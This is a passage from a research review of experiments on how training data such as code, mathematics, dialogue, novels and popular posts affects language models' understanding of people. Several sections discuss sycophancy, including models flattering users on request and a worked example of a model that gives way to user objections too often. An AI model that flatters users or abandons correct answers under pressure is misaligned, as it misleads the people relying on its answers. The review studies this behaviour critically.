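Training after pretraining affected accuracy less than model size did. Across the 17 models, instruction-tuned versions did somewhat better than base models and were less affected by the wording of the question. Within OLMo 2, SFT and DPO helped the smaller models with false beliefs, but post-training lowered the largest model's accuracy on true beliefs. Mid-training made no clear difference. The gap in accuracy between true-belief and false-belief stories had already appeared during pretraining. OLMo 2 7B mastered basic grammar within 25 billion tokens but needed at least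 300 billion to stay above chance on these stories.

### Weighing candor against kindness

None of these tests measures what a model does when the accurate answer would hurt someone. Murthy and Qian (2025), in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, report a study of this trade-off that they carried out with colleagues at Harvard and elsewhere. They borrowed a model of polite speech that psychologists had fitted to people's behavior. A friend has baked an awful cake and asks how it tastes, and the speaker chooses among possible remarks. Each remark u has a total value, which determines how likely the speaker is to make it:

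U(u) = ω_inf · U_inf(u) + ω_soc · U_soc(u) + ω_pre · U_pre(u)

P(u) ∝ exp(α · U(u))

U_inf is how well the remark conveys the truth, U_soc is how good it makes the listener feel, and U_pre is how well it makes the speaker come across as they want to. The ω's are the weights on these goals, and α is how consistently the speaker picks the best remark. φ describes the image the speaker wants to project, from purely kind (0) to purely informative (1).

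Suppose the cake deserves one star and the third goal has no weight. Suppose also that "terrible" has an informational value of 2 and a social value of 0, "good" has 0 and 2, and "not amazing" has 1.5 and 1. If α is 1 and the informational and social weights are both 0.5, the speaker says "not amazing" 39% of the time and each of the others 30%. If the informational weight is 0.9 and the social weight is 0.1, "terrible" rises to 52% and "good" falls to 11%. The researchers recorded which remarks a language model chose, then found the weights that best explained those choices.

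By default, reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before they answer) projected more concern for informing the listener than for pleasing them. When asked to make the person feel good instead, models in every family projected a kind image and put a high weight on self-presentation, but low weights on both informing the listener and actually making them feel better. Murthy and Qian had predicted this pattern for sycophancy. The instruction moved the models further than it moves people, and the sharpest change came between no reasoning and a little. A model that is blunt by default can therefore still flatter well on request, which fits the earlier point that flattery depends more on a model's defaults than on its ability.

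The part of the study most relevant to training data used two open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The team trained each model on two sets of preference data, UltraFeedback (synthetic) and Anthropic's HH-RLHF (from people), using two training methods, DPO and PPO (a form of reinforcement learning). They measured the weights at regular intervals during training for all eight combinations. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback left both models with a higher weight on information than HH-RLHF did, but the choice of starting model had a more persistent effect than either the preference data or the training method. The researchers attribute this to "base model and pretraining data".

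The experiment can't establish that attribution, because both starting points were "Instruct" versions, which had already been through their developers' own post-training. The lasting difference between Qwen and Llama could come from pretraining, from that earlier post-training or from both. Comparing only two models also can't show whether more mathematics in training makes a model less eager to please, as the hypothesis would predict. Qwen is known for being better at mathematics, but the two models differ in nearly everything else too. The result does suggest that a short round of preference training doesn't erase a model's existing tendencies.

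### Models trained further on code or mathematics

A better comparison would be between a general model and a copy of it trained further on code or mathematics. The two would share an architecture, a size and all their earlier training data, so any difference in social reasoning would have to come from the extra training. Developers often make code models this way, but no published comparison seems to give theory-of-mind scores for both models.

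The closest available comparison is between a base model and its reasoning version, since developers train reasoning largely on mathematics, code and other problems with checkable answers. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that reasoning versions did better than base models overall but worse on questions about true beliefs, and that the word "thinks" affected reasoning versions even more. They suggest that reasoning training specializes a model for explicit false-belief questions at the expense of broader ability.

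This result does not show that training on mathematics does harm. Only two of the six model families, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, had reasoning versions in the test, and those versions had also been through other kinds of post-training, including training on instruction data. The test also compares the probabilities of two possible next words, so the reasoning models could not reason before answering, which is the skill their training was meant to improve.

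Even comparing a model with a version of it trained further on code would require a third version, given the same amount of extra training on general text. Without it, a drop in theory of mind after 100 billion tokens of code could come from the code or from forgetting, because any new training overwrites some of what the model knew. An improvement could likewise come from the extra training rather than from anything specific to code.

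### What else differs between models

A more basic problem with comparisons across families is that several things change at once. Kouwenhoven and colleagues estimate that each additional billion parameters raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.05 (a little over one percentage point for a model that starts at 50%). Families and versions differed by around 0.34 on the same scale, about as much as seven billion parameters would add. That difference combines the effects of architecture, amount of training, data mixture and everything else that developers do differently, and the statistical analysis cannot separate these effects.

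Most developers don't publish their training mixtures, so usually a model's scores can't be compared with its mixture. In this group, only OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and K2-V2 come with open training data. Even if theory-of-mind scores rose with the share of social text across these three models, the pattern could be due to chance, and the scores might track the share of code or the number of training tokens just as closely. Adding more sizes from each family wouldn't help much, because models in a family mostly share a mixture.

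Test leakage also complicates comparisons of released models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched for their stories in the open training data and found no copies, but nobody outside Meta, Google or Alibaba can do the same for Llama, Gemma or Qwen. Variants of the stories are harder to rule out, since the best-known version, in which Sally looks for an object that Anne has moved, is a classic psychology test. A corpus with more discussion of people probably also contains more retellings of that test, so a model trained on it might score higher because it has learned about people or because it has learned that particular story. To separate these explanations, Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose removing such stories from the data before pretraining.

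## Experiments that add code, mathematics or simulation

Data ablations avoid most of the problems with comparing released models, because only the training mixture changes. Each mixture needs a separate training run, so the models are small. Researchers mostly run these experiments to learn whether code improves reasoning. None of the code experiments below reported results on flattery or persuasion, but several included a test that involves understanding people.

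In the most recent one, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures. The mixtures combined three sources of web text with three sets of proportions:

| Proportions | Web pages | Code | Curated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Balanced | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Code-heavy | 25% | 45% | 30% |

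The curated text included Wikipedia, academic papers, books and discussions from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Fan and colleagues tested every model on 20 benchmarks, then correlated the scores with the share of code. The table shows five results for the 1-billion-parameter models before SFT. The p-values follow from the correlations and the number of mixtures; the paper does not report them.

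| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with code share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Picking the likely next sentence about an everyday activity | −0.94 or −0.80 | 0.01 or less |
| PIQA | Knowing how physical objects behave | −0.77 | 0.015 |
| SocialIQA | Explaining people's motives and reactions | +0.51 | 0.16 |
| BoolQ | Answering yes-or-no factual questions | +0.35 | 0.36 |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | +0.24 | 0.53 |

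The paper gives two different figures for HellaSwag at this size. Fan and colleagues conclude that code may help with more abstract social reasoning but harm physical reasoning, because it rarely describes the physical world. They count the last three benchmarks as social, although only SocialIQA is really about people. If they are right, the hypothesis is wrong about code, at least for the part of user modeling that SocialIQA measures.

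### What a correlation of 0.51 is worth

With nine mixtures, a correlation of 0.51 could easily arise by chance. The standard test converts a correlation *r* across *n* mixtures into a *t* statistic:

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²)) = 0.51 × √(7 / 0.74) ≈ 1.57

With seven degrees of freedom, a correlation at least this far from zero comes up about 16% of the time when the true correlation is zero. The correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.23 to 0.88, so the data are consistent with anything from a mild harm to a very strong benefit.

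Fan and colleagues also tested 20 benchmarks. If code had no effect on any of them, we would still expect about three to show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative. The correlations for HellaSwag and PIQA are much stronger, so they are less likely to be due to chance.

A correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. SocialIQA scores that rose steadily by half a point would give a higher correlation than scores that rose erratically by five points. The version of SocialIQA in this experiment has 1,954 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives a model's score a standard error of about one percentage point. A half-point difference would matter little in practice even if it were real.

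The more serious problem is that code was not the only thing that changed. If *c* is the percentage of code, the other two shares in every mixture are:

web = 115 − 2c

curated = c − 15

Each ten points of extra code therefore came with twenty points less web text and ten points more curated text. Because the three shares change in fixed proportion, SocialIQA's correlation with curated text is also exactly +0.51, and with web text exactly −0.51. No statistical method can separate their effects using these mixtures. The code-heavy mixtures contained three times as much curated text as the web-heavy ones, including books and StackExchange threads, in which people describe and answer each other. The experiment therefore can't rule out that SocialIQA improved because of the extra novels and forum threads, as the hypothesis would predict.

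The same problem affects the stronger results. HellaSwag scores may have fallen because web pages dropped from 65% to 25% of the mixture, and not because of the code that partly replaced them. Comparing the web-heavy mixture with one of 45% web text, 45% code and 10% curated text would have shown the effect of replacing web pages with code while keeping everything else the same.

Fan and colleagues applied SFT to every model using the same instruction data. At 1 billion parameters, the correlation between a mixture's SocialIQA scores before and after SFT was 0.82, so mixtures that did well before SFT mostly did well after it. In the smaller models, the correlation was only 0.30. The models received no preference training, which might have erased the differences between mixtures that remained after SFT in the larger model.

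The effects of data can also reverse with model size. FineWeb-Edu is a web dataset filtered for educational content. Compared with the lightly filtered RefinedWeb, it raised accuracy on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) by 5.0 points in the small models but lowered it by 4.4 points in the larger ones. The larger models had only about four times as many parameters, and the assistants people use are far larger than either. This is a good reason to put little trust in small-scale results about social reasoning, including those that favour the hypothesis.

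### Holding the human text constant

An older experiment, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen's *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024), addressed the replacement problem directly by training models with 374 million parameters in two ways. In the "competitive" version, every model was trained on 132 billion tokens, of which between 0% and 90% were code. In the "additive" version, every model was trained on the same 132 billion tokens of web text, with code added until it made up half of the total. The team trained five models for each combination, each from a different random seed, which helps to separate real effects from chance.

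The additive version adds code without removing human text, so it can separate the effect of more code from the effect of less human text, which Fan and colleagues' mixtures can't. But the models with more code also train for longer, so Petty and colleagues trained additional models in which the extra tokens were ordinary text.

The task closest to user modeling was about implicature, or what people mean beyond their literal words. In one question, someone asks "But aren't you afraid?" and gets the reply that sharks never attack anybody. The model has to decide whether that means yes or no. Petty and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy at each share of code:

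| Task | Accuracy without code | Change per ten points of code, competitive | Change per ten points of code, additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicature | about 52% | −0.1 points | +0.1 points |
| General knowledge | about 24% | −0.8 points | −1.0 points |
| Three-digit arithmetic | 17–20% | +1.2 points | +3.3 points |

Petty and colleagues list implicature among the tasks that code harms, but the slopes are tiny and have opposite signs. The results don't show that code is harmless either, because guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right, and a model at 52% has barely learned the task and has little ability to lose. A larger model that understood most of these exchanges might or might not lose that ability when code replaced conversation.

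Code did affect performance on tasks where the models had learned something. One such task was turning active sentences into passive ones after some fine-tuning. At 50% code in the additive version, the fitted accuracy was about 64%, compared with 82% for models given the same number of extra tokens of ordinary text. So code can make a model worse at handling language even when it doesn't replace any of the language data, perhaps because code takes up some of the model's limited capacity. The capacity argument from the biography experiments would imply a larger effect in small models than in large ones.

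The effects of code varied across all the multiple-choice tasks much more than chance would produce (p = 0.0002 in the competitive version), but the average effect was not significantly different from zero. Adding code thus makes the model better at some things and worse at others, and a score averaged over many tasks will hide most of these differences.

### Averages that hide social reasoning

This is the main difficulty with the largest set of experiments on code, *To Code, or Not To Code?* Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 64 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. One experiment trained six 470-million-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. Relative to the model trained without code, average accuracy on reasoning in ordinary language peaked at 25% code, where it was 3.4% higher. It did not fall much until code exceeded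 about 75%, and at 100% it was 18.3% lower. Factual knowledge declined as the share of code rose, by 3.4% at 25% code and 31% at 75%.

SocialIQA was one of the 11 tasks in Aryabumi and colleagues' reasoning average, but they don't report it separately. In their best result for early code, a model trained first on code and then mostly on text averaged 53.3%, compared with 49.0% for a model trained only on text. The average would have risen by the same amount if SocialIQA had fallen by five points and the other ten tasks had gained 5.2 points each. Fan and colleagues found that mixtures that improved one commonsense benchmark tended to make others worse, which suggests that such a fall is a real possibility.

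The advantage of early code was also short-lived. Aryabumi and colleagues gave several models a "cooldown", a final stage on 40 billion tokens of better text, mathematics, instructions and code, which resembles mid-training. Code made up 20% of it for all the models in this table:

| Training before cooldown | Text tokens | Code tokens | Reasoning before cooldown | Reasoning after cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
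| Text only | 400 billion | none | 49.0% | 54.1% |
| Half code throughout | 200 billion | 200 billion | 51.8% | 53.2% |
| Half code, then mostly text | 280 billion | 120 billion | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Code, then mostly text | 180 billion | 220 billion | 53.3% | 52.1% |

After the final stage, the text-only model rose from last to second, and the model that began with code fell from first to last. The text-only model was trained on its first 8 billion tokens of code in this stage and gained five points, but the better text and the instructions may explain the gain equally well. If a relatively short final stage can reorder the mixtures on general reasoning, it might also erase a difference in social reasoning between two base models. Fan and colleagues' finding that SocialIQA rankings mostly persisted through SFT suggests otherwise, but their models had no such stage.

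These experiments also show that code datasets contain human writing. A fifth of the code-first model's first-stage data was in markup languages, and over half of those documents were in Markdown, which programmers use for instructions and project descriptions. Petty and colleagues left the comments in their code and suspect that having explanations next to the programs contributed to the benefits they found. An experiment that removed comments and documentation would better test whether formal text alone teaches a model anything about people.

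### Code and keeping track of changes

Training on code might still help with one part of theory of mind, tracking events. In experiments described in the previous sections, GPT-4o answered questions about beliefs more accurately when a program tracked events for it. If training on code teaches a model to do that tracking itself, the model should get some of the same benefit.

Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, compared released models with versions that developers had trained further on code. To test tracking, they described the contents of seven boxes and up to 12 changes, such as moving a map from one box to another, then asked the model what each box held at the end. The code versions did clearly better for Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters and for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The gains were small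 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and for Gemma, and neither version of those two models beat a good random baseline once a box had changed more than once or twice.

The amount of code may explain part of this pattern, since DeepSeek's code model was trained on another 2 trillion tokens and the two smaller Llama code models on another 500 billion. Model size also seems to matter, because the 13-billion-parameter Llama gained clearly more than the 7-billion-parameter one from the same amount of extra data. But none of the comparisons included the control described earlier, a model trained on an equal amount of extra ordinary text.

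Training on mathematics helped much less. Llemma, a 34-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics after code, got 47.9% of the non-trivial questions right, against 45.5% for the code model it started from. A version of Mistral trained on worked mathematical solutions mostly did worse than the original. Kim and colleagues warn that the amount of data may explain this, because the Mistral version had about a hundredth as much extra data as the code models. The models trained on larger mathematics datasets had already trained on code, so they may already have had any benefit that code and mathematics share.

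The box task also doesn't test whether a model can track false beliefs, because nobody in it leaves the room or is wrong about what a box contains. A model could follow every move correctly and still wrongly assume that Sean knows his book is in the basket.

### Training models to reason

Developers now add much of their mathematics and code after pretraining, in the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Few of the problems used in this stage involve people. If training on problems that don't involve people weakened a model's understanding of beliefs and motives, reasoning models should do worse on theory-of-mind tests than the ordinary models they are built from.

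*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary models on three benchmarks, including ToMBench, and found that the reasoning models generally did no better. One pair it compared, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, shares a base model. Answers reached through longer reasoning tended to be wrong more often, and capping the length of reasoning improved the reasoning models' scores. Ordinary models scored higher when asked to reason step by step. This suggests that a moderate amount of reasoning helps, but models trained on hard mathematics may reason for too long.

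De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found more benefit from reasoning. They gave psychological tests to reasoning models including GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude, and also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off. Reasoning made little difference on the easier tests. With or without it, Claude got full marks on stories about an object that is moved while someone is away, including versions about what one character thinks another believes. On new stories with small changes designed to mislead a model that relies on familiar patterns, Claude averaged 71% with reasoning and 50% without it.

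In one of these stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself and pointed out that Jake had just put the toys there. De Haan and colleagues therefore think reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach, but does not give it a new kind of social understanding.

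This could also explain why the two papers disagree. De Haan and colleagues reviewed older benchmark results and saw the biggest advantage for reasoning models on FANToM, a test that gives credit only if the model correctly answers every question of a given type about a conversation. If there are five questions, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time, independently, will get all five right 33% of the time. At 90% accuracy, it will get all five right 59% of the time. A modest gain in reliability therefore looks much larger under this kind of scoring than when each question counts separately.

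Even careful reasoning failed on some stories. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Since the flower was never hidden, Adu will see on returning that it is gone. In its reasoning, Claude labelled this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. All four reasoning models scored zero on both versions of this story, as did Claude without reasoning. The standard test appears so often in these models' training data that they mistake a different story for it, and more reasoning doesn't help if it starts from that mistake.

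The set of modified stories has only 14 questions, and the 21-point gap comes from six of them. Switching reasoning off also doesn't undo the training that produced it, so the comparison measures the value of writing out intermediate steps, not the effect of mathematical training on Claude's understanding of people. The pair of DeepSeek models is a better test of that effect, and it shows no general improvement.

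Reinforcement learning on social problems may not fix this. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that it failed to give small models a theory of mind that carried over to new kinds of test. An unchanged theory-of-mind score also doesn't rule out a change in flattery, since agreement with users' opinions can rise after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, as a later section describes.

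### Learning about agents without human text

Simulation plays a small part in these experiments. Aryabumi and colleagues replaced a tenth of an all-code training mixture with formally verified synthetic Python problems, and average performance on natural-language reasoning improved by a relative 9%. The effect is large for so little data, but the problems contain no agents with beliefs to infer.

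A simulated world can contain such agents. Andreas used a very simple one, an artificial encyclopedia. No person wrote its articles, but a network trained on them learned to infer what their simulated authors believed. A model can therefore learn to infer an agent's beliefs without reading any human writing. But it can't learn from a simulation which beliefs, motives and habits are common among people unless the designer builds them in.

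This gap could affect flattery in a way that the hypothesis doesn't predict. Imagine a model that has learned conversation entirely from simulated partners who object mainly when they have good reason to. They object to 90% of wrong answers and only 5% of right ones. If the model's answers are right 80% of the time, then after an objection the probability that its answer was wrong is:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 82%

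Giving way is sensible in that world. Suppose, though, that real users object to 40% of right answers, because they are proud or have misremembered something. The same calculation then gives a 36% chance that the answer is wrong, so the model should usually keep it. A model that carried its old policy over to real users would give way far too often, even if it had never read any flattering text, because it would be reasoning soundly from wrong assumptions about people.

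The designer could make the simulated partners more varied, so that some object with evidence and others out of stubbornness. The model would then do better in training by considering what a partner says before giving way, and that habit should transfer better to people than a fixed response to objections. But many real objections, such as "are you sure?", contain no evidence either way, so the model has to rely on how often its training partners were right. Making that proportion realistic requires data about real people, though perhaps much less than a web-scale corpus contains.

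## Experiments that add dialogue, fiction or social media

Experiments that vary social text come from several fields with different aims. Linguists train small models on the speech that children hear, mostly to study how children learn language. Literary scholars and the National Library of Norway have tested what novels contribute, and a group of machine-learning researchers has tested popular Twitter posts. None of these experiments measured flattery or persuasion, so they bear only on the user-modeling part of the hypothesis. Most do so indirectly, because few tested theory of mind.

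### Dialogue

Much of the work on dialogue is connected with the BabyLM challenge, in which researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) compared five kinds of text in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, using about 29 million words of each. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and RoBERTa, a model of similar size that fills in hidden words. The grammar score is how often a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. The similarity score is the correlation between the model's ratings of word similarity and human ratings.

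| Training text | GPT-2 grammar | GPT-2 similarity | RoBERTa grammar | RoBERTa similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real talk between children and caregivers | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% | 0.14 |
| Similar conversations written by GPT-4 | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% | 0.27 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.20 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% | 0.34 |
| BabyLM mix of speech, storybooks and Wikipedia | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% | 0.30 |

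Dialogue had no consistent advantage. GPT-2 learned more grammar from subtitles than from Wikipedia, but it did not do better than Wikipedia training when trained on real conversations with children, which also led to the lowest similarity scores in both GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Feng and colleagues point out that most of these transcripts involve children aged two to five and contain disfluencies and transcription errors. Shuffling the utterances within each real conversation lowered grammar scores by about one point in GPT-2 and 2.4 in RoBERTa, so the models learned a little from the order of replies. The grammar and similarity tests don't involve beliefs or motives, and Feng and colleagues list theory-of-mind tests among those still to add.

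Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, used a test closer to user modeling. They trained a 135-million-parameter model on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers, split into three-turn excerpts. They showed it something a caregiver had said and two possible replies, the child's real one and a random one of the same length. They left out replies that repeated the caregiver's words, because the repetition would have made the real reply too easy to spot. The table compares this model with the challenge's baseline, which was trained on the full BabyLM mix.

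| Test | Dialogue only | BabyLM mix |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the real reply | 64.3% | 58.1% |
| Keeping track of objects | 30.7% | 28.1% |
| Knowledge of the world | 50.2% | 51.9% |
| Grammar, words that children hear | 65.5% | 77.7% |
| Grammar, wider vocabulary | 56.1% | 72.2% |

The six-point advantage on replies is unlikely to be chance, since the team held out about 8,000 pairs for evaluation and the standard error is about half a point. The skill is still modest. A model that could identify the right reply in 29% of the pairs and chose at random in the rest would score 64.3%, and one that could do so in 16% would score 58.1%. The two models also differed in more than the kind of text they were trained on. Child-directed speech makes up about 30% of the standard BabyLM corpus, so the comparison is between some dialogue and only dialogue. The model trained only on dialogue gained on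 replies but had much worse grammar.

Padovani and colleagues then used DPO to train the model to prefer suitable replies. With 18,000 pairs containing children's real replies, its score rose to 68.4%. When a Llama model wrote the preferred replies instead, the score rose only to 64.9%. Part of this difference must come from the test, which also uses real transcripts. But using model-written replies lost most of the benefit, and developers increasingly replace human text with model-written text in the later stages of training. The team also tried reinforcement learning with four kinds of reward, including another model's rating of each reply, and all four lowered the score.

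Other BabyLM work leaves the question about dialogue open. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) tested models on 2,250 conversational items based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, such as being relevant and saying enough. Models trained on up to 100 million tokens did better than those trained on up to 10 million, but worse than children. That comparison varies the amount of text, not the kind. *CLASS-IT* (2025) compares conversational data with question-answering data for instruction tuning, but it evaluates the models on the BabyLM challenge's standard tasks and does not test how they treat a user.

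### Novels

Fiction describes what characters think and feel more openly than most text does, so it should be a good source for learning about people. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trained two versions of BERT, an older model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. One learned from 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels.

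On unseen Wikipedia articles, the version trained partly on novels was slightly worse overall, guessing 63% of hidden words correctly against 65%. But it was consistently better at predicting a few dozen words, including "she", "them", "know", "want", "could" and "asks", even though it had learned from a quarter less of Wikipedia. The list also includes "scorer" and the pound sign, so not every gain has to do with people.

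On unseen novels, the version trained partly on fiction correctly predicted 66% of the words, while the other version predicted 54%. The fiction-trained version's loss was about one bit per word lower. Roland and So ranked the passages by how much training on novels had improved the predictions, then read the top passage from each of 50 authors. All the passages they read had more than one character, and most came from a turning point in the story. In one, a woman in a hospital bed sees her visitor clench his jaw and takes it as a sign that he wants to argue. A model that connects expressions with intentions could predict such a passage better, as Andreas's argument implies. But so could a model that had only memorized the stock phrases of romance novels, and Roland and So did not give either model a theory-of-mind test.

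In a much larger experiment, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues found that fiction made a model slightly worse on average (*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, 2024). Their work was meant to help the Norwegian government decide how to compensate authors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 40 billion words that included no copyrighted books from publishers. They then trained copies of it for another 10,000 steps on different kinds of copyrighted text and tested the copies on 28 Norwegian tasks.

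| Text in the extra training | Words available | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 5.3 billion | −1.4% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.2% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | +6.4% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | +6.5% |

The tasks included translation, summarization, reading comprehension and general knowledge, but not reasoning about what people believe or feel. Training on novels is unlikely to help a model much with factual questions about Norway. The model trained on fiction did excel at producing varied text, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of what fiction contributes, such as the ability to understand a plot.

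Something other than fiction itself may have caused the small loss. All the copies trained for the same number of steps, so the model went through the novels more than twice as often as it would have the nonfiction. The comparison also lacks a copy trained for another 10,000 steps on the original corpus, so extra training alone might explain part of the change.

### Stories in which characters believe different things

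In many stories, all the characters know the same facts, so a model can follow the plot without separating one character's beliefs from another's. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) built ExploreToM, a program designed to produce stories in which characters' beliefs differ.

A language model first suggests a setting, with characters, rooms, objects and topics of conversation. A program then builds a plot from a fixed set of actions, such as leaving a room, moving an object or telling someone news in private. For each action, hand-written rules update the state of the world and what every character believes about it, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. If Beth salts an apple while Charles watches and Anne is out of the room, the program records that Charles knows about the salt and Anne does not. A character can also watch in secret, or miss something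 while looking at a phone. Because the program keeps this record, it can generate questions and correct answers without a language model.

ExploreToM also searches for plots that a chosen model finds difficult. It extends plots a few actions at a time and gives each unfinished plot *s* a score:

f(s) = g(s) + 0.1 × (1 − r(s))

Here g(s) is the share of questions about the plot that the model answers correctly, and r(s) is the share of 50 random continuations that meet the user's requirements, such as having three characters. The search favours plots with low scores. For example, if the model answers 40% of the questions about a plot correctly and 60% of its continuations meet the requirements, the plot scores 0.44 and is chosen over one that scores 0.60. Finally, a language model can rewrite the list of actions as a natural story. A human reader agreed with 99% of the answers for the plain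 plots and 89% for the rewritten stories.

Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 79,700 of these questions. The model's accuracy rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, an older false-belief test, and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, which asks about beliefs about beliefs. Gains on two other tests were smaller, and on FANToM, which uses long conversations, the score stayed below 1%. ToMi is also easy to improve on with this training, because characters in its stories only enter rooms, leave them and move objects, and ExploreToM's stories include all three actions.

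Sclar and colleagues then fine-tuned five more models on equal amounts of data from the same generator, varying the share of stories that needed theory of mind for at least one question from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They found that a high share was crucial for doing well on ToMi. This is the cleanest evidence here that a kind of text affects theory of mind, because every model learned from stories about people and objects, and only the need to separate the characters' beliefs changed. But the models were fine-tuned on questions with answers, and the result might not hold for pretraining on ordinary stories.

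Stories that need theory of mind may also be rare in text that wasn't selected for them. When Sclar and colleagues generated simple plots at random, at least 78% contained no question whose answer depended on which character it was about. They suspect that much ordinary training text, such as news, has the same problem. If so, the share of social text in a corpus would be a poor guide to how much practice a model gets at reasoning about beliefs. For example, many forum threads in which everyone has read the same post might teach a model less about this than a few mystery novels.

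ExploreToM doesn't fit the hypothesis neatly either. Its stories are a kind of fiction, but their plots come from a simulated world, and the hypothesis predicts that simulation should make a model worse at user modeling. The stories seem to have helped because the simulation contained people with different beliefs. This agrees with Andreas's result from the artificial encyclopedia.

A later experiment casts doubt on how far such training carries over to other tests. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on up to three sets of theory-of-mind questions, with 900 from each. Training on ExploreToM alone lowered its accuracy on a set of FANToM questions from 27% to 14.5%. On OpenToM, which was not used in training, the seven trained versions scored 57% to 62%, and the untrained model scored 59% when asked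 to reason step by step. Sclar and colleagues found a small gain on OpenToM, but they used a different method and far more questions. The two papers suggest that a model can easily learn one style of false-belief story without becoming much better at the others.

### Popular posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether trivial but engaging social media posts harm a language model, as some people fear they harm human readers. They selected "junk" posts from a million Twitter posts, choosing those under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, replies and shares. Their control posts were over 100 tokens and had no engagement. They continued the pretraining of four finished chat models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, on about 1.2 million tokens of either the junk or the control posts, then repeated a short round of instruction tuning.

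They also mixed the two sets in different proportions for Llama 3 8B. The table shows accuracy on science questions with written reasoning, performance on long documents, a risk score for harmful requests, and three personality scores. The personality scores come from multiple-choice questions about what to do in everyday situations.

| Share of junk posts | Science | Long documents | Risk | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Agreeableness |
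|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra posts | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 75.6 |
| 0% (all control) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 21.9 | 39.7 | 75.3 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 21.8 | 39.3 | 75.0 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 24.0 | 29.4 | 68.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 28.3 | 74.1 | 66.8 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 47.0 | 75.7 | 64.3 |

The decline in reasoning is steady and large. The models often failed because they answered without reasoning first, as one would expect after training on very short texts. Ten times as much instruction tuning still left the model 17 points below its original score on the science questions.

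The personality results are much less convincing. Half of the rise in psychopathy came from the control posts alone, and the score was lower at 50% junk than at 0%. Xing and colleagues also tried a second definition of junk, in which GPT-4o mini picked out sensational or superficial posts. These posts raised agreeableness from 70.6 to 82.0, whereas popular short posts lowered it. Neither change is evidence about flattery, because the personality test includes no user opinion for the model to defer to.

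The design also confounds length with popularity, because the junk posts were both shorter and more popular than the controls. When the team separated the two, popularity had the larger effect on science questions (16.6 points, against 10.0 for length), but shortness raised risk more (by 28.6 points, against 6.4 for popularity). Much of the apparent damage to safety may therefore come from training on short fragments of any kind.

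The average effects are also uncertain because each group has only four models. Xing and colleagues call an effect non-trivial if it exceeds 0.3 standard deviations, but its standard error would be about 0.7 if the groups were independent. The groups share the same starting models, so the comparison is more precise than that, but four models is still very few.

The experiment's main limitation as a test of the hypothesis is that both sets of posts are social media, so it varies which posts a model learns from but not the share of social text. The posts also amount to only about a five-millionth of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, and the model trains on them after it has already become an assistant. The experiment shows how easily a finished model changes when it trains on one narrow kind of text, but not what the same posts would do if they were spread through trillions of other tokens.

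Still, popularity records how readers reacted, which most training text doesn't, and a post with thousands of likes pleased at least some of them. If any of these datasets could teach a model to flatter, it would probably be this one, but unfortunately the team didn't test for it.

### Comparing sources across the web

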